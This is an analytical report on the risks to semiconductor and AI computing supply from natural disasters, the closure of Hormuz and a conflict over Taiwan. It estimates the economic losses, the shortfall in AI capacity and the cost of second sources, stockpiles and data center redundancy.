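In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, and raised fears of a worldwide chip shortage. By common estimates, mines there supply 70 to 90 percent of the world's very pure natural quartz. Manufacturers melt silicon in crucibles made from this quartz, then pull out crystals and slice them into wafers. Impurities in ordinary quartz would contaminate the silicon.

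The two mining companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, stopped work on September 26. Commentators warned that wafer production could falter within months and noted that trucks left the mines on a single road. The flood did more damage to roads, railways and power lines than to the mines. Sibelco was producing and shipping again by about October 10, and The Quartz Corp restarted later that month. No major chipmaker reported lost production, and no lasting rise in wafer prices followed.

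Inventories explain much of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The mining companies held processed quartz, crucible makers had their own supplies, and wafer makers had finished crucibles. Together these lasted much longer than the interruption. The warnings were right about the concentration but gave too little weight to these inventories. Helene is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a year-long closure, which could have exhausted the inventories.

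### Helium and gas after the closure of Hormuz

The war that damaged Amazon's Gulf data centers also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to most shipping. Qatar had exported about 30 percent of the world's helium through the strait, along with much of the liquefied natural gas that fuels Taiwan's power stations.

Fabs use helium to cool wafers evenly and to detect leaks, and no other gas can replace it affordably in most of these uses. Taiwan was unusually exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of Taiwan's rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026) gives 86 percent. Both figures come from customs data on rare gases, which are overwhelmingly helium. Iranian strikes on Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex cut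 the country's helium export capacity by about 14 percent, and QatarEnergy, the state company, expected repairs to take three to five years. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz would therefore restore most but not all of the supply.

In April, TSMC told investors that it bought helium from several regions, held a safety stock and expected no near-term effect on production. It did not say how many days the stock would last. Helium is hard to store for long because the liquid slowly boils away, and the containers that carry it by sea usually keep it for only about 35 to 48 days. Recycling helps more than storage, because a fab that recovers 80 percent of its helium has to buy only a fifth as much and has much less to replace when a supplier fails. TSMC expanded its recycling after a helium shortage in 2021, and recovery rates now reach 80 to 90 percent, according to figures that Simorre obtained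 from a Taiwanese research institute.

Buyers turned to other countries for helium. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) found that the United States had become the main supplier to all three by July, despite a further disruption from a temporary Chinese export ban. The world was still short of helium in October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026). Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that one of three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, had restricted deliveries. But Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any plants shutting down.

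TSMC's results also show no obvious loss. Its third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, as 박 (2026) reported in the Korean news article *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. The company had forecast at most $45.8 billion. Revenue is an indirect measure of output, since higher prices could hide a small fall, though not easily a large one. Smaller chipmakers have had a harder time. In April, a Taiwanese industry analyst told Simorre that companies without recycling equipment faced longer delivery times and shrinking profits. If helium became even scarcer, suppliers would probably favor the makers of expensive chips, and shortages would appear in cars and household electronics before AI accelerators.

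The gas supply seemed more alarming because Taiwan stores so little. Natural gas generates about 48 percent of Taiwan's electricity, and Qatar supplied 34 percent of that gas in 2025, so about 16 percent of the island's power depended on Qatari gas. The table compares stocks reported during the first months of the war.

| Supply | Stock, in days of normal use |
|---|---|
| Natural gas, Taiwan | 11–12 |
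| Natural gas, Japan | About 21 |
| Natural gas, South Korea | At least 52 (storage capacity) |
| Coal, Taiwan | 40 |
| Crude oil, Taiwan | 140 |

The Japanese and Korean figures come from a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026), which gives 11 days of gas for Taiwan. *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 12 days and is the source of the coal and oil figures. Taiwan will require 14 days of gas from 2027.

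A stock of 11 days does not mean that the lights go out on the twelfth, because other supplies keep arriving:

days until the stock runs out = stock ÷ (1 − share of normal supply still arriving)

Without Qatar's third of the supply, but with the rest arriving on schedule, 11 days of gas would last 11 ÷ 0.34, or about 32 days. Taiwan also had a few weeks of gas already at sea, which gave its state gas importer, CPC, time to find replacements. CPC bought cargoes from the United States and Australia, some originally meant for Japan and South Korea. According to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026), published in May, the government reported no electricity shortages since the war began. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) reports that supplies were still stable in late July, when fighting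 spread to the Red Sea and officials brought forward their winter planning.

This has raised Taiwan's energy costs without reducing its chip production. In April, the state power company, Taipower, expected extra costs of $2.8 billion to $2.9 billion for the year. By August, it expected its fuel costs to rise by more than NT$120 billion ($3.77 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). The government chose not to pass the first increases on to consumers, so fabs also avoided much of the cost.

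A worse gas shortage would not necessarily stop the fabs either. TSMC uses about 9 percent of Taiwan's electricity, and the island could generate more than nine times what TSMC uses even without Qatari gas. In *Silicon’s Achilles heel is energy supply* (2026), Oxford Economics expects the authorities to protect chipmakers at first and let the shortage fall on households and less valuable industries. That protection has limits, because fabs also need the smaller companies that deliver their chemicals and repair their machines. The outcome in 2026 also depended on tankers reaching Taiwan, which a blockade could prevent.

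### How a disaster spreads through suppliers

In *Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), Vasco Carvalho, Makoto Nirei and colleagues measured how the 2011 Japanese earthquake affected companies far from the damage. They used a credit-reporting agency's records of about a million Japanese firms, including each firm's main suppliers and customers. They compared firms outside the disaster area that had suppliers or customers inside it with similar firms that had none.

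In the following year, sales growth was between 3 and 4 percentage points lower for firms with a supplier in the disaster area and about 3 points lower for firms with a customer there. Those firms' other trading partners were also affected, but less. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster and its aftermath reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points that year, although the worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 percent of national output. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between firms because it comes from a model of the whole economy. Comparing firms can show that some did worse than others, but not how much better they would all have done without the earthquake.

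An average over a million firms also understates the harm to a company that depends on one irreplaceable part. Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar (2019) studied American factories owned by Japanese companies after the same earthquake. In the following months, the factories' output fell almost as much, in percentage terms, as their imports of parts, which suggests they could find almost no substitutes in the short run. Nvidia would be in a similar position if it lost TSMC's Tainan fabs. The companies that assemble its servers could do little with the memory, boards and cooling equipment they already had.

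An earthquake in Tainan could also interrupt some memory production in Icheon or Cheongju, South Korea, even if the plants there were undamaged. TSMC already uses its 3-nanometer process to make base dies for high-bandwidth memory, the bottom chips on which manufacturers stack the memory.

The Japanese estimates apply less well to companies that use AI. A car factory needs a new control chip for every car, so it stops when deliveries stop, but a data center keeps running. Losing a fab would hurt chip designers, server makers and construction firms within months, while most AI users would face higher prices and slower growth in capacity.

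## Economic estimates of losing chip production and of duplicating it

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of global output. Only about a third of that would come directly from missing chips. A second set of chip plants would reduce that part of the loss, but not the losses from disrupted shipping and financial markets.

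### War and blockade over Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics modeled several scenarios for the Taiwan Strait. In the worst, China invades, the United States intervenes, and the fighting stays regional and non-nuclear. The economists estimated the losses from chip shortages, disrupted trade and falling financial markets.

The economists started from each country's chip production capacity in 2024. Losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips (the kind that compute rather than store data) and 31 percent of less advanced ones. In a war, China would also stop its own chip exports, which are mostly older types. The model assumes factories cut output in proportion to the chips they lack. Outside China, production falls 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for other goods that contain chips, such as cars. The economists then traced the effect on suppliers, such as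 the metal producers that sell to carmakers.

For trade, they assumed that the United States and China stop trading entirely, that American allies and China impose 50 percent tariffs on each other, and that East Asian ports lose capacity. If an industry faces both a chip shortage and lost exports, the model counts only the larger loss. The financial shock is about the size of the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

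These inputs allow a rough estimate of the direct loss. Industries that use chips directly add almost $6 trillion a year to world output. If a third of that is in China, where the model cuts production by 30 percent, the direct loss worldwide is about $3.4 trillion. Some of that results from China's export ban, so the loss of Taiwan's chips accounts for less than the full amount.

A blockade that leaves Taiwan's fabs intact but stops all exports from the island is closer to a loss of chips alone. In that scenario, world output falls 5.3 percent, or about $5.9 trillion. Production drops 60 percent for advanced electronics and 30 percent for cars and home electronics, a direct loss of between $1.8 trillion and $3.6 trillion. Knock-on effects, new tariffs and a milder financial shock account for the rest of the fall in output.

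Bloomberg Economics assumed that both scenarios last a year so that its results would be comparable. It thinks a war of a few months is plausible and expects a blockade to last much less than a year. But months of fighting could damage fabs that take years to replace.

The estimated loss depends heavily on the assumption that output falls in proportion to chip supply. If every factory that uses chips stopped completely, the loss in a war would exceed 15 percent of world output. Stockpiles and substitutes would lower the estimate. The 2011 earthquake in Japan supports the assumption for the first few months, since factories that relied on Japanese parts found almost no replacements. Over a full year, the assumption is probably too pessimistic, because companies would redesign some products around chips they could still buy.

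### Other estimates and why they differ

Bloomberg's earlier estimate of the cost of a war, from January 2024, was about $10 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. This agrees with its later estimate, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both come from the same organization. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research group, also estimates that a war would cost $10 trillion. Its estimate for a blockade, published on its website Vision of Humanity, is $2.7 trillion, less than half of Bloomberg's.

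Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, calculated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or knock-on effects. About $1.6 trillion of that was revenue companies would lose for lack of Taiwanese chips. Revenue includes the cost of the parts a company buys, so this figure can't be compared directly with a fall in output. Still, both blockade estimates are close to the direct part of Bloomberg's, which suggests that the estimates differ mainly in how far they assume the damage would spread.

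The largest predicted loss for the United States comes from a confidential report that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, commissioned for its members in 2022. According to Taiwan News, the report predicted that American output would fall 11 percent if the country lost Taiwan's chips. Bloomberg Economics estimates an American loss of 3.2 percent in a blockade and 6.6 percent in a war. Outsiders cannot tell which assumptions explain the gap without seeing the report. The association was lobbying Congress for fab subsidies in 2022.

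Lin Jones and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, estimated in a 2023 working paper that a major disruption would raise US logic chip prices by up to 59 percent. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, publicized the figure. A price estimate assumes that buyers who pay enough can still get chips, and in that case the harm is modest. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) finds that a 50 percent tariff on imported chips would cost the United States 0.40 percent of GDP in the first year. The comparison is loose because a tariff leaves the supply in place, but it shows that higher prices alone would not cause a depression.

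The price matters even less for AI. Epoch AI estimates that processors make up 13 to 14 percent of spending on AI chip components, so a 59 percent increase in their price would raise the total cost of components by about 8 percent. Buyers already waiting for accelerators would pay that, and losing the supply entirely would hurt them far more.

| Estimate | Scenario | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
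| Bloomberg Economics | War, one year | World output | −9.6%, $10.6 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade, one year | World output | −5.3%, about $5.9 trillion |
| Vision of Humanity | Blockade | Cost to the world economy | $2.7 trillion |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Activity at risk, without knock-on effects | Well over $2 trillion |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Loss of Taiwan's chips | US output | −11% |
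| Trade commission economists | Major disruption of supply | US price of logic chips | Up to +59% |

Some widely quoted estimates of war costs have little to do with chips. Magnier, writing in the South China Morning Post, reported that sanctions by the Group of Seven countries against China would cost $3 trillion. The underlying study, by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group, counted trade and financial flows at risk of disruption, not lost output. Adding its figure to Bloomberg's total would count some losses twice, because Bloomberg's estimate already uses tariffs to represent sanctions. CSIS's *Scared Strait* predicts that financial markets would react well before the rest of the economy. The first trillions lost would probably be in share values, which could partly recover if the crisis passed quickly.

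### How a halt in deliveries would affect AI capacity

Bloomberg's chip model uses trade data from 2022, before the AI boom, and none of these studies estimates the loss of AI capacity itself. A simple formula can do so. If capacity doubles every *T* months, it normally grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) over *d* months. If deliveries stop for those *d* months, it stays where it was. At the end it is therefore this fraction of its trend:

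capacity ÷ trend = 2^(−*d*/*T*)

Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to computing capacity now double every 9 months. It also estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, which gives almost the same doubling time. With *T* = 9, a one-year halt would leave the world with 40 percent of the capacity it expected. Growth has slowed since an older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every 7 months. At that rate, a one-year halt would leave 30 percent.

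| Length of halt | Doubling every 7 months | Every 9 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| 6 months | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| 12 months | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 24 months | 9% | 16% | 25% |

With a 9-month doubling time, the shortfall after a year is 60 percent. The earlier figure of 52 percent was based on the slower growth of data centers' power capacity.

A fall to 40 percent of trend would leave the world with the same AI capacity it had a year before. If production then resumed at its old level and grew at its old pace, capacity would stay a year behind its former path. Most of the harm would fall on people and companies that had been counting on the growth, while existing users could keep the capacity they have unless someone outbid them.

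Chips already in production delay the shortfall but do not reduce it. After an earthquake, they would keep deliveries going for about four months, but the first new accelerators would also take about four months to come out once the fabs restarted. A year without fabrication would therefore still mean a year without deliveries. A blockade would trap the unfinished chips in Taiwan and stop deliveries from the island immediately. Shipments could restart quickly after the blockade ended if workers had kept the plants running.

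Chips that customers have received but not yet switched on are a buffer against lost production, though they would still need buildings and power. By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, installing them all would have raised running capacity by a quarter, or about three months of growth at today's pace.

Production outside Taiwan would also reduce the shortfall. If a share *a* of deliveries continued, capacity would end at *r* + *a*(1 − *r*) of its trend, where *r* is the fraction from the first formula. If 10 percent of deliveries continued, a one-year halt would leave capacity at 46 percent of trend instead of 40 percent.

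Wear would reduce capacity slightly. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that retirements have little effect on the total. Owners would also keep old chips longer during a shortage. If 5 percent of chips failed for good during the year, 10 percent of deliveries continued, and operators installed everything they had in storage, capacity would end the year at about 53 percent of its trend.

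Users would notice a smaller loss than that if software kept improving. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. Part of the gain came from newer chips, which a halt would cut off, but engineers could keep finding ways to run more work on existing chips.

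### The 2021 estimate for self-sufficiency

The standard estimate of the cost of chip independence comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, an April 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. It considers a scenario in which every major region made all the chips it used in 2019. The report estimates that this would require at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and $45 billion to $125 billion a year in extra running costs, and that chip prices would rise by 35 to 65 percent.

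The estimates are consistent with each other. Spreading $1 trillion over ten years and adding the running costs gives $145 billion to $225 billion a year. Chip sales in 2019 were about $412 billion, and 35 to 65 percent of that is $144 billion to $268 billion. Sales had nearly doubled by 2025, so the same plan would cost much more now.

The report used this figure to argue against self-sufficiency and recommended a more limited program of perhaps $50 billion in American incentives. It also estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take at least three years and $350 billion.

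No region has attempted full self-sufficiency. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and a 25 percent investment tax credit, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. TSMC's Arizona project was awarded up to $6.6 billion in grants, of which the company had received $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. Japan promised up to 1.2 trillion yen for TSMC's Kumamoto plants, and Germany promised 5 billion euros for its Dresden plant. The US tax credit may cost more than the grants, since $100 billion of qualifying investment would earn a $35 billion credit.

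In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the schedule would depend on the market. The company is also adding a 3-nanometer fab in Japan. But it is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, so its output abroad has to grow very fast to become a larger share of its total output.

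Oxman (2026), the head of a technology trade group, told Congress that chip companies plan to spend about $1 trillion on new fabs worldwide through 2030. The sum matches the 2021 estimate only by coincidence, since most of these companies are building to meet demand, often in the places that already dominate chip production. The U.S. share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2022, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025). In 2024, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity would fall from 69 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2032, while the U.S. share would rise from zero to 28 percent.

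### The cost gap between Arizona and Taiwan

Published figures for the cost gap range from 10 percent to a factor of five, mostly because they measure different things. TrendForce reports that Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, says constructing a fab costs four to five times as much in the United States. When Huang gave the same ratio in January 2023, it covered buildings and facilities but not the chipmaking machines.

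Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights found that total production costs are only about 10 percent higher in Arizona than in Taiwan, according to Wccftech. Labor is about 2 percent of the cost in such an automated plant, and machines cost about the same everywhere. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) criticizes commentators for putting Arizona's costs at up to double Taiwan's. It describes one popular figure, 150 percent, as a rule of thumb for the first fab at a new site with an unskilled workforce.

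Huang and Hutcheson can both be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a fab in Taiwan costs $20 billion, with $4 billion for the building and $16 billion for the machines. If the owner writes off the building over 20 years and the machines over 5, the yearly charge is $0.2 billion plus $3.2 billion, or $3.4 billion. In Arizona the building costs 4.5 times as much, which raises the charge to $4.1 billion, about 21 percent more. If such charges are half the cost of a wafer, the wafer costs about 10 percent more. The split between building and machines is an assumption, but the gap would stay moderate as long as machines dominate the total.

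Other estimates are higher. According to SemiWiki, an industry website, production in America often costs over 25 percent more than in Taiwan. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost between 5 and 20 percent more. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC needed four years to bring operations to normal at WaferTech, the fab it opened in Washington State in the 1990s, and that profit margins there stayed 20 to 25 percent below those on identical products from Taiwan.

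TSMC's accounts give the best evidence of what its overseas fabs cost it today. The company expects them to reduce its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, about $187 billion a year, the later reduction would be $5.6 billion to $7.5 billion a year. TSMC can afford this with a gross margin of 67.7 percent. Its Arizona business earned it NT$14.6 billion, about $460 million, in the second quarter of 2026, though analysts quoted by TrendForce expect depreciation on the next fabs to reduce that business's profits. These figures already include the benefit of subsidies and any higher prices customers pay, so the full cost to society is larger.

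The premium adds very little to the cost of AI chips. If the processor is 14 percent of the component cost, making it 25 percent more expensive raises the total component cost by 3.5 percent.

### Packaging and memory

A second source can produce only as many accelerators as its lowest-capacity stage allows. If plants outside Taiwan could fabricate 30 percent of the processors but package only 10 percent, a blockade would reduce accelerator production to 10 percent of its former level.

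The United States has its smallest share of chip production in packaging. In a survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), part of the US Commerce Department, estimated the American share of assembly, testing and packaging at below 2 percent, compared with 12 percent of fabrication. It also estimated that plants in Taiwan, China, South Korea and Malaysia packaged 85 percent of the chips that American companies sold. In July 2026 TSMC was still preparing the site of its first packaging plant in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building another nearby and plans to begin production in 2028. TSMC expects to put only 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 investment into packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined.

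The imbalance matters because the four largest designers of AI chips consumed over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI's estimates. In an emergency, governments could switch fabs from phone processors to AI chips once the designers had adapted their products, but they could redirect little advanced packaging because AI chips already use nearly all of it. A packaging plant outside Taiwan would therefore probably protect more AI capacity per dollar than another logic fab, at least until packaging and logic capacity were in balance.

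Memory is a separate problem because it depends on South Korea. Memory made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52 percent in early 2024. SK Hynix plans to stack and package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana from 2028, but the memory chips will still come from Korean fabs. Even if the United States could make accelerators without Taiwan, a loss of Korean memory could still stop production.

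### Full duplication, second sources and stockpiles

Redundancy pays for itself if the losses it prevents, multiplied by their probability, exceed its cost:

break-even yearly probability = extra cost per year ÷ loss avoided in a cutoff

If losing Taiwan's chips cost the world $250 billion a month, the loss over a year would be $3 trillion, which is within the range of direct losses in Bloomberg's blockade scenario.

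Full duplication would cost $145 billion to $225 billion a year on the 2021 estimate and would avoid the whole $3 trillion loss. It would therefore break even if the probability of that loss were 5 to 7.5 percent a year. At today's scale of chip use, the break-even probability could easily be twice as high.

A partial second source costs far less, because the plants sell chips in normal times and only their extra expense counts. TSMC's reduced margin comes to about $6.5 billion a year. If the 35 percent tax credit applied to the whole $265 billion planned for Arizona, it would cost another $93 billion, or $9.3 billion a year over a decade, bringing the total to about $16 billion a year. If those plants could maintain 30 percent of Taiwan's supply, including packaging, they would avoid $900 billion of the loss in a one-year cutoff. The spending would break even if the annual probability of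 such a cutoff were 1.8 percent.

A stockpile suits some chips much better than others. About a third of TSMC's revenue comes from chips for phones, cars and other products outside high-performance computing. A three-month supply of these would cost roughly $40 billion, if buyers pay 2.5 times what TSMC charges to make them. Holding it would cost $8 billion a year, assuming interest, storage and obsolescence total 20 percent of its value annually. If these chips account for half of the monthly loss from a halt in production, the stockpile would avoid $375 billion in losses. It would therefore break even if the chance of a halt were 2.1 percent a year.

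| Option | Extra cost per year | Loss covered in a one-year cutoff | Break-even, one-year cutoff | Break-even, three-month cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duplication | $145–225 billion | 12 months | 5–7.5% | 19–30% |
| Second source for 30% | About $16 billion | Equivalent of 3.6 months | 1.8% | 7% |
| Three-month stockpile, non-AI chips | About $8 billion | Equivalent of 1.5 months | 2.1% | 2.1% |

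The thresholds would be two thirds higher if a year without Taiwan's chips cost $1.8 trillion and about half as high if it cost $5.9 trillion. The last column matters because most interruptions would probably be short. A stockpile provides all its benefit in the first three months, while a fab abroad is worth its cost only if the interruption is long.

Bloomberg Economics considers both war and a total blockade unlikely but gives no probabilities. A one-in-five chance of a year-long cutoff within ten years works out to about 2.2 percent a year, which is just enough to justify a partial second source or a stockpile but far too little to justify full duplication. Even an analyst who doubles that estimate should compare full duplication with the partial option. Going from 30 percent duplication to 100 percent would cost an extra $129 billion to $209 billion a year, which is justified only if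 the annual probability of a cutoff is above about 6 percent.

Stockpiling does not work for AI accelerators, because holding back three months of deliveries would keep running capacity three months behind, or about 21 percent lower at the current growth rate, until a crisis came. Stockpiling makes more sense for cheap chips, since a carmaker missing a part worth a few dollars cannot finish a $40,000 car.

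The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* (2023) proposes such a stockpile. American companies that use chips, such as carmakers and weapons manufacturers, would get a 25 percent tax credit on chip inventories above 45 days of supply. A carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on chips and keeps 90 days' worth would have about $123 million in chips above the threshold and receive a credit of about $31 million. The institution also recommends that the Defense Department buy key chips years ahead, in some cases enough to last a weapon's whole life.

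TSMC had 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, but this was not a reserve. Inventory rose because the company was starting 2-nanometer production, and a blockade would trap any stock held at a plant in Taiwan.

### Why chip buyers have not paid for redundancy

Buyers did not demand a second source of AI chips years ago, though one appears to be cheap. A New York Times investigation that appeared in The Spokesman-Review found that executives focused on competition and profit margins and treated the danger to Taiwan as an afterthought. Officials had warned executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm about the risk, including a possible blockade, according to Taiwan News.

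Private incentives explain much of why chip designers don't pay for a second source. Suppose that a second source costs a designer $1 billion a year, and that a cutoff without one would cost the designer $20 billion in profit and everyone else $180 billion. The designer breaks even on the second source if the chance of a cutoff is 5 percent a year, while society as a whole breaks even at 0.5 percent. If the chance is 2 percent, the designer rationally declines, even though society would gain from the second source. A rival without a second source can also charge less in every year without a cutoff.

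Chip designers had some incentive to line up a second supplier, because a designer that still had chips when its competitors had none could charge enormous prices, unless governments rationed the supply. But they also had a practical reason to stay with TSMC, because no other manufacturer could match its technology.

The gap between private and public benefit is the best argument for subsidies, though it does not justify every method. ITIF estimates that a 25 percent tariff on imported chips would cost the average American $170 in the first year. Across roughly 340 million people, that is about $58 billion, more than the $39 billion in CHIPS Act manufacturing incentives. Technology companies help fund ITIF, and its model leaves out the benefits of greater security. Still, a tariff raises the price of all imported chips, while a grant can directly fund a packaging plant where one is missing.

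### The silicon shield

Duplicating Taiwan's fabs could make a war more likely. Many people in Taiwan describe the chip industry as a "silicon shield". In this view, China hesitates to attack because it needs the chips, and the United States has a reason to defend the island because it needs them too. The United States might lose that reason once it could make its own chips.

A small increase in the chance of war would cancel the benefit of a second source. The partial second source above saves $0.9 trillion in a year-long cutoff, but Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost $10.6 trillion, and fabs in Arizona would not reduce the remaining $9.7 trillion. The saving disappears if the chance of war rises by more than about 9 percent of its original value, for example from 2 percent a year to 2.2 percent. This calculation counts only money, and including the deaths in such a war would strengthen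 the argument.

Taiwan's chip industry may deter a Chinese attack, but how much is uncertain. China's claim to the island is decades older than TSMC, and Bloomberg Economics describes unification as central to the Communist Party's legitimacy. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China loses 11 percent of its output, partly because its trade with the West collapses, which would happen even if Taiwan made no chips. Foreign dependence on Taiwan's chips could also tempt China to impose a blockade, since factories abroad would run short of chips within weeks and foreign governments might press Taiwan to concede. Those governments could hold out longer if their countries had several months of chips in stock and some production outside Taiwan, which would make a blockade less attractive.

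The shield probably influences decisions in Washington more than in Beijing. President Trump has questioned why the United States should defend Taiwan, even though American companies depend on it. If the United States became fully self-sufficient in chips, it would have one less reason to do so. A second source for 30 percent of supply would leave most of that reason in place.

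## Trials and costings of spreading AI work across data centers

A second source of chips would protect future supply, but it would not help a company whose data center has just burned down. That company needs room at another site. The earlier rule for availability zones also gives the spare capacity that an operator needs to survive the loss of *m* out of *k* equal sites:

spare capacity = *m*/(*k* − *m*) × load

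A system spread across ten sites needs spare capacity equal to 11 percent of its load to survive the loss of one site, compared with 50 percent for a system spread across three.

### The price of idle chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that an AI data center typically costs $44 billion in capital per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the building, power equipment, land and labor account for the rest. Other estimates range from $35 billion, by the brokerage Bernstein, to $50 billion to $60 billion, by Nvidia, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Foxconn expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

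Epoch AI also estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, with the capital cost spread over the life of the equipment. That would rise to about $13 billion if the chips lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if they lasted seven. The table applies the $44 billion and $8.5 billion figures to a load of one gigawatt.

| Loss to survive | Spare capacity | Capital cost | Cost per year |
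|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 10 | 11% | $4.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 1 site of 5 | 25% | $11 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 1 site of 3 | 50% | $22 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 2 sites of 3 | 200% | $88 billion | $17 billion |

Leaving the reserve chips idle would save little money, because electricity is only about 7 percent of the yearly cost on Epoch AI's assumptions. More sites make the reserve cheaper, as long as no more than *m* of them fail together. Ten sites on one grid could all lose power at once, which would take the reserve offline too.

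Even the cheapest reserve in the table is hard to justify for ordinary work. If each of the ten sites has a 1 percent yearly chance of a loss that takes a year to repair, the average loss is 1 percent of the load. That share costs $85 million a year to provide, while the reserve costs about $940 million. The reserve is worth its cost only if users value the lost service at more than 11 times what it costs to provide. If repairs took a month, the multiple would be above 130. Some hospital uses might be worth that much, but most office work would not be.

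Operators also lose revenue when they leave chips idle while customers are waiting for them. Arnold (2026), an analyst at BloombergNEF, expects the 14 largest listed data center operators to spend close to $750 billion this year. An 11 percent reserve on everything they build would cost roughly $80 billion more, and in every year without a disaster, a company that used its share to serve customers would earn more than rivals that kept theirs idle. Idle chips also become outdated, so a reserve bought four years before an earthquake would do much less work per watt than new equipment by the time it was needed.

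A better reserve is capacity already running work that can wait. If a site failed, training runs and overnight jobs elsewhere would stop, and their chips would serve users instead. An operator with *k* full sites can lose *m* of them and still handle its urgent work, without buying extra capacity, if the urgent share of its load is at most (*k* − *m*)/*k*. With three sites, it could lose one if two thirds of its load were urgent, and two if only one third were.

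Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes this flexibility as a design goal for its Fairwater data centers, which can switch between training and other AI work. Switching still takes time, because the chips must load different models and the site needs enough network capacity to reach users. The reserve of training capacity may also be shrinking relative to the load, since the IEA finds that AI's energy use has shifted from training toward inference.

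### Cheaper protection

Several measures cost far less than keeping chips idle. The table ranks them by how much protection each provides for its cost. The figures for the network link and the priority rules are rough guesses.

| Measure | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Distant copy of a 535-billion-parameter model | $200 a month |
| Hourly checkpoints sent to a distant site | $100,000 a year for the link |
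| Priority rules at a large provider | $10 million a year |
| Smaller fallback model | Mainly testing, or about $40,000 for local machines |
| Guaranteed capacity at a second provider | $8.5 million a year per megawatt |

*Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) gives 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training, which covers the weights, the gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and the running averages that guide the next step. A model with 535 billion parameters would therefore take up about 8.6 terabytes. This is an upper bound for a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state), which can leave out the gradients. Cloud storage typically costs about $23 per terabyte per month, so even a model with ten trillion parameters would cost less than $4,000 a month to store. At the same price, storing a copy of the 858 terabytes that the South Korean government lost in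 Daejeon would have cost about $20,000 a month.

Training data takes more space if it includes video, but storing a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) still costs only about $23,000 a month. A company that spends billions on a training run has no good financial reason to keep the only copy of anything on one campus.

How often to send a checkpoint depends on what an hour of work is worth. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt site costs about $970,000 an hour. If it sends a checkpoint to a distant site every six hours, a disaster would destroy three hours of work on average, worth about $3 million. Hourly checkpoints would cut the average loss to about $500,000. For Wojdyla's model, they would need a link of about 19 gigabits per second. Without a distant copy, a company could lose a 100-day run worth $2.3 billion.

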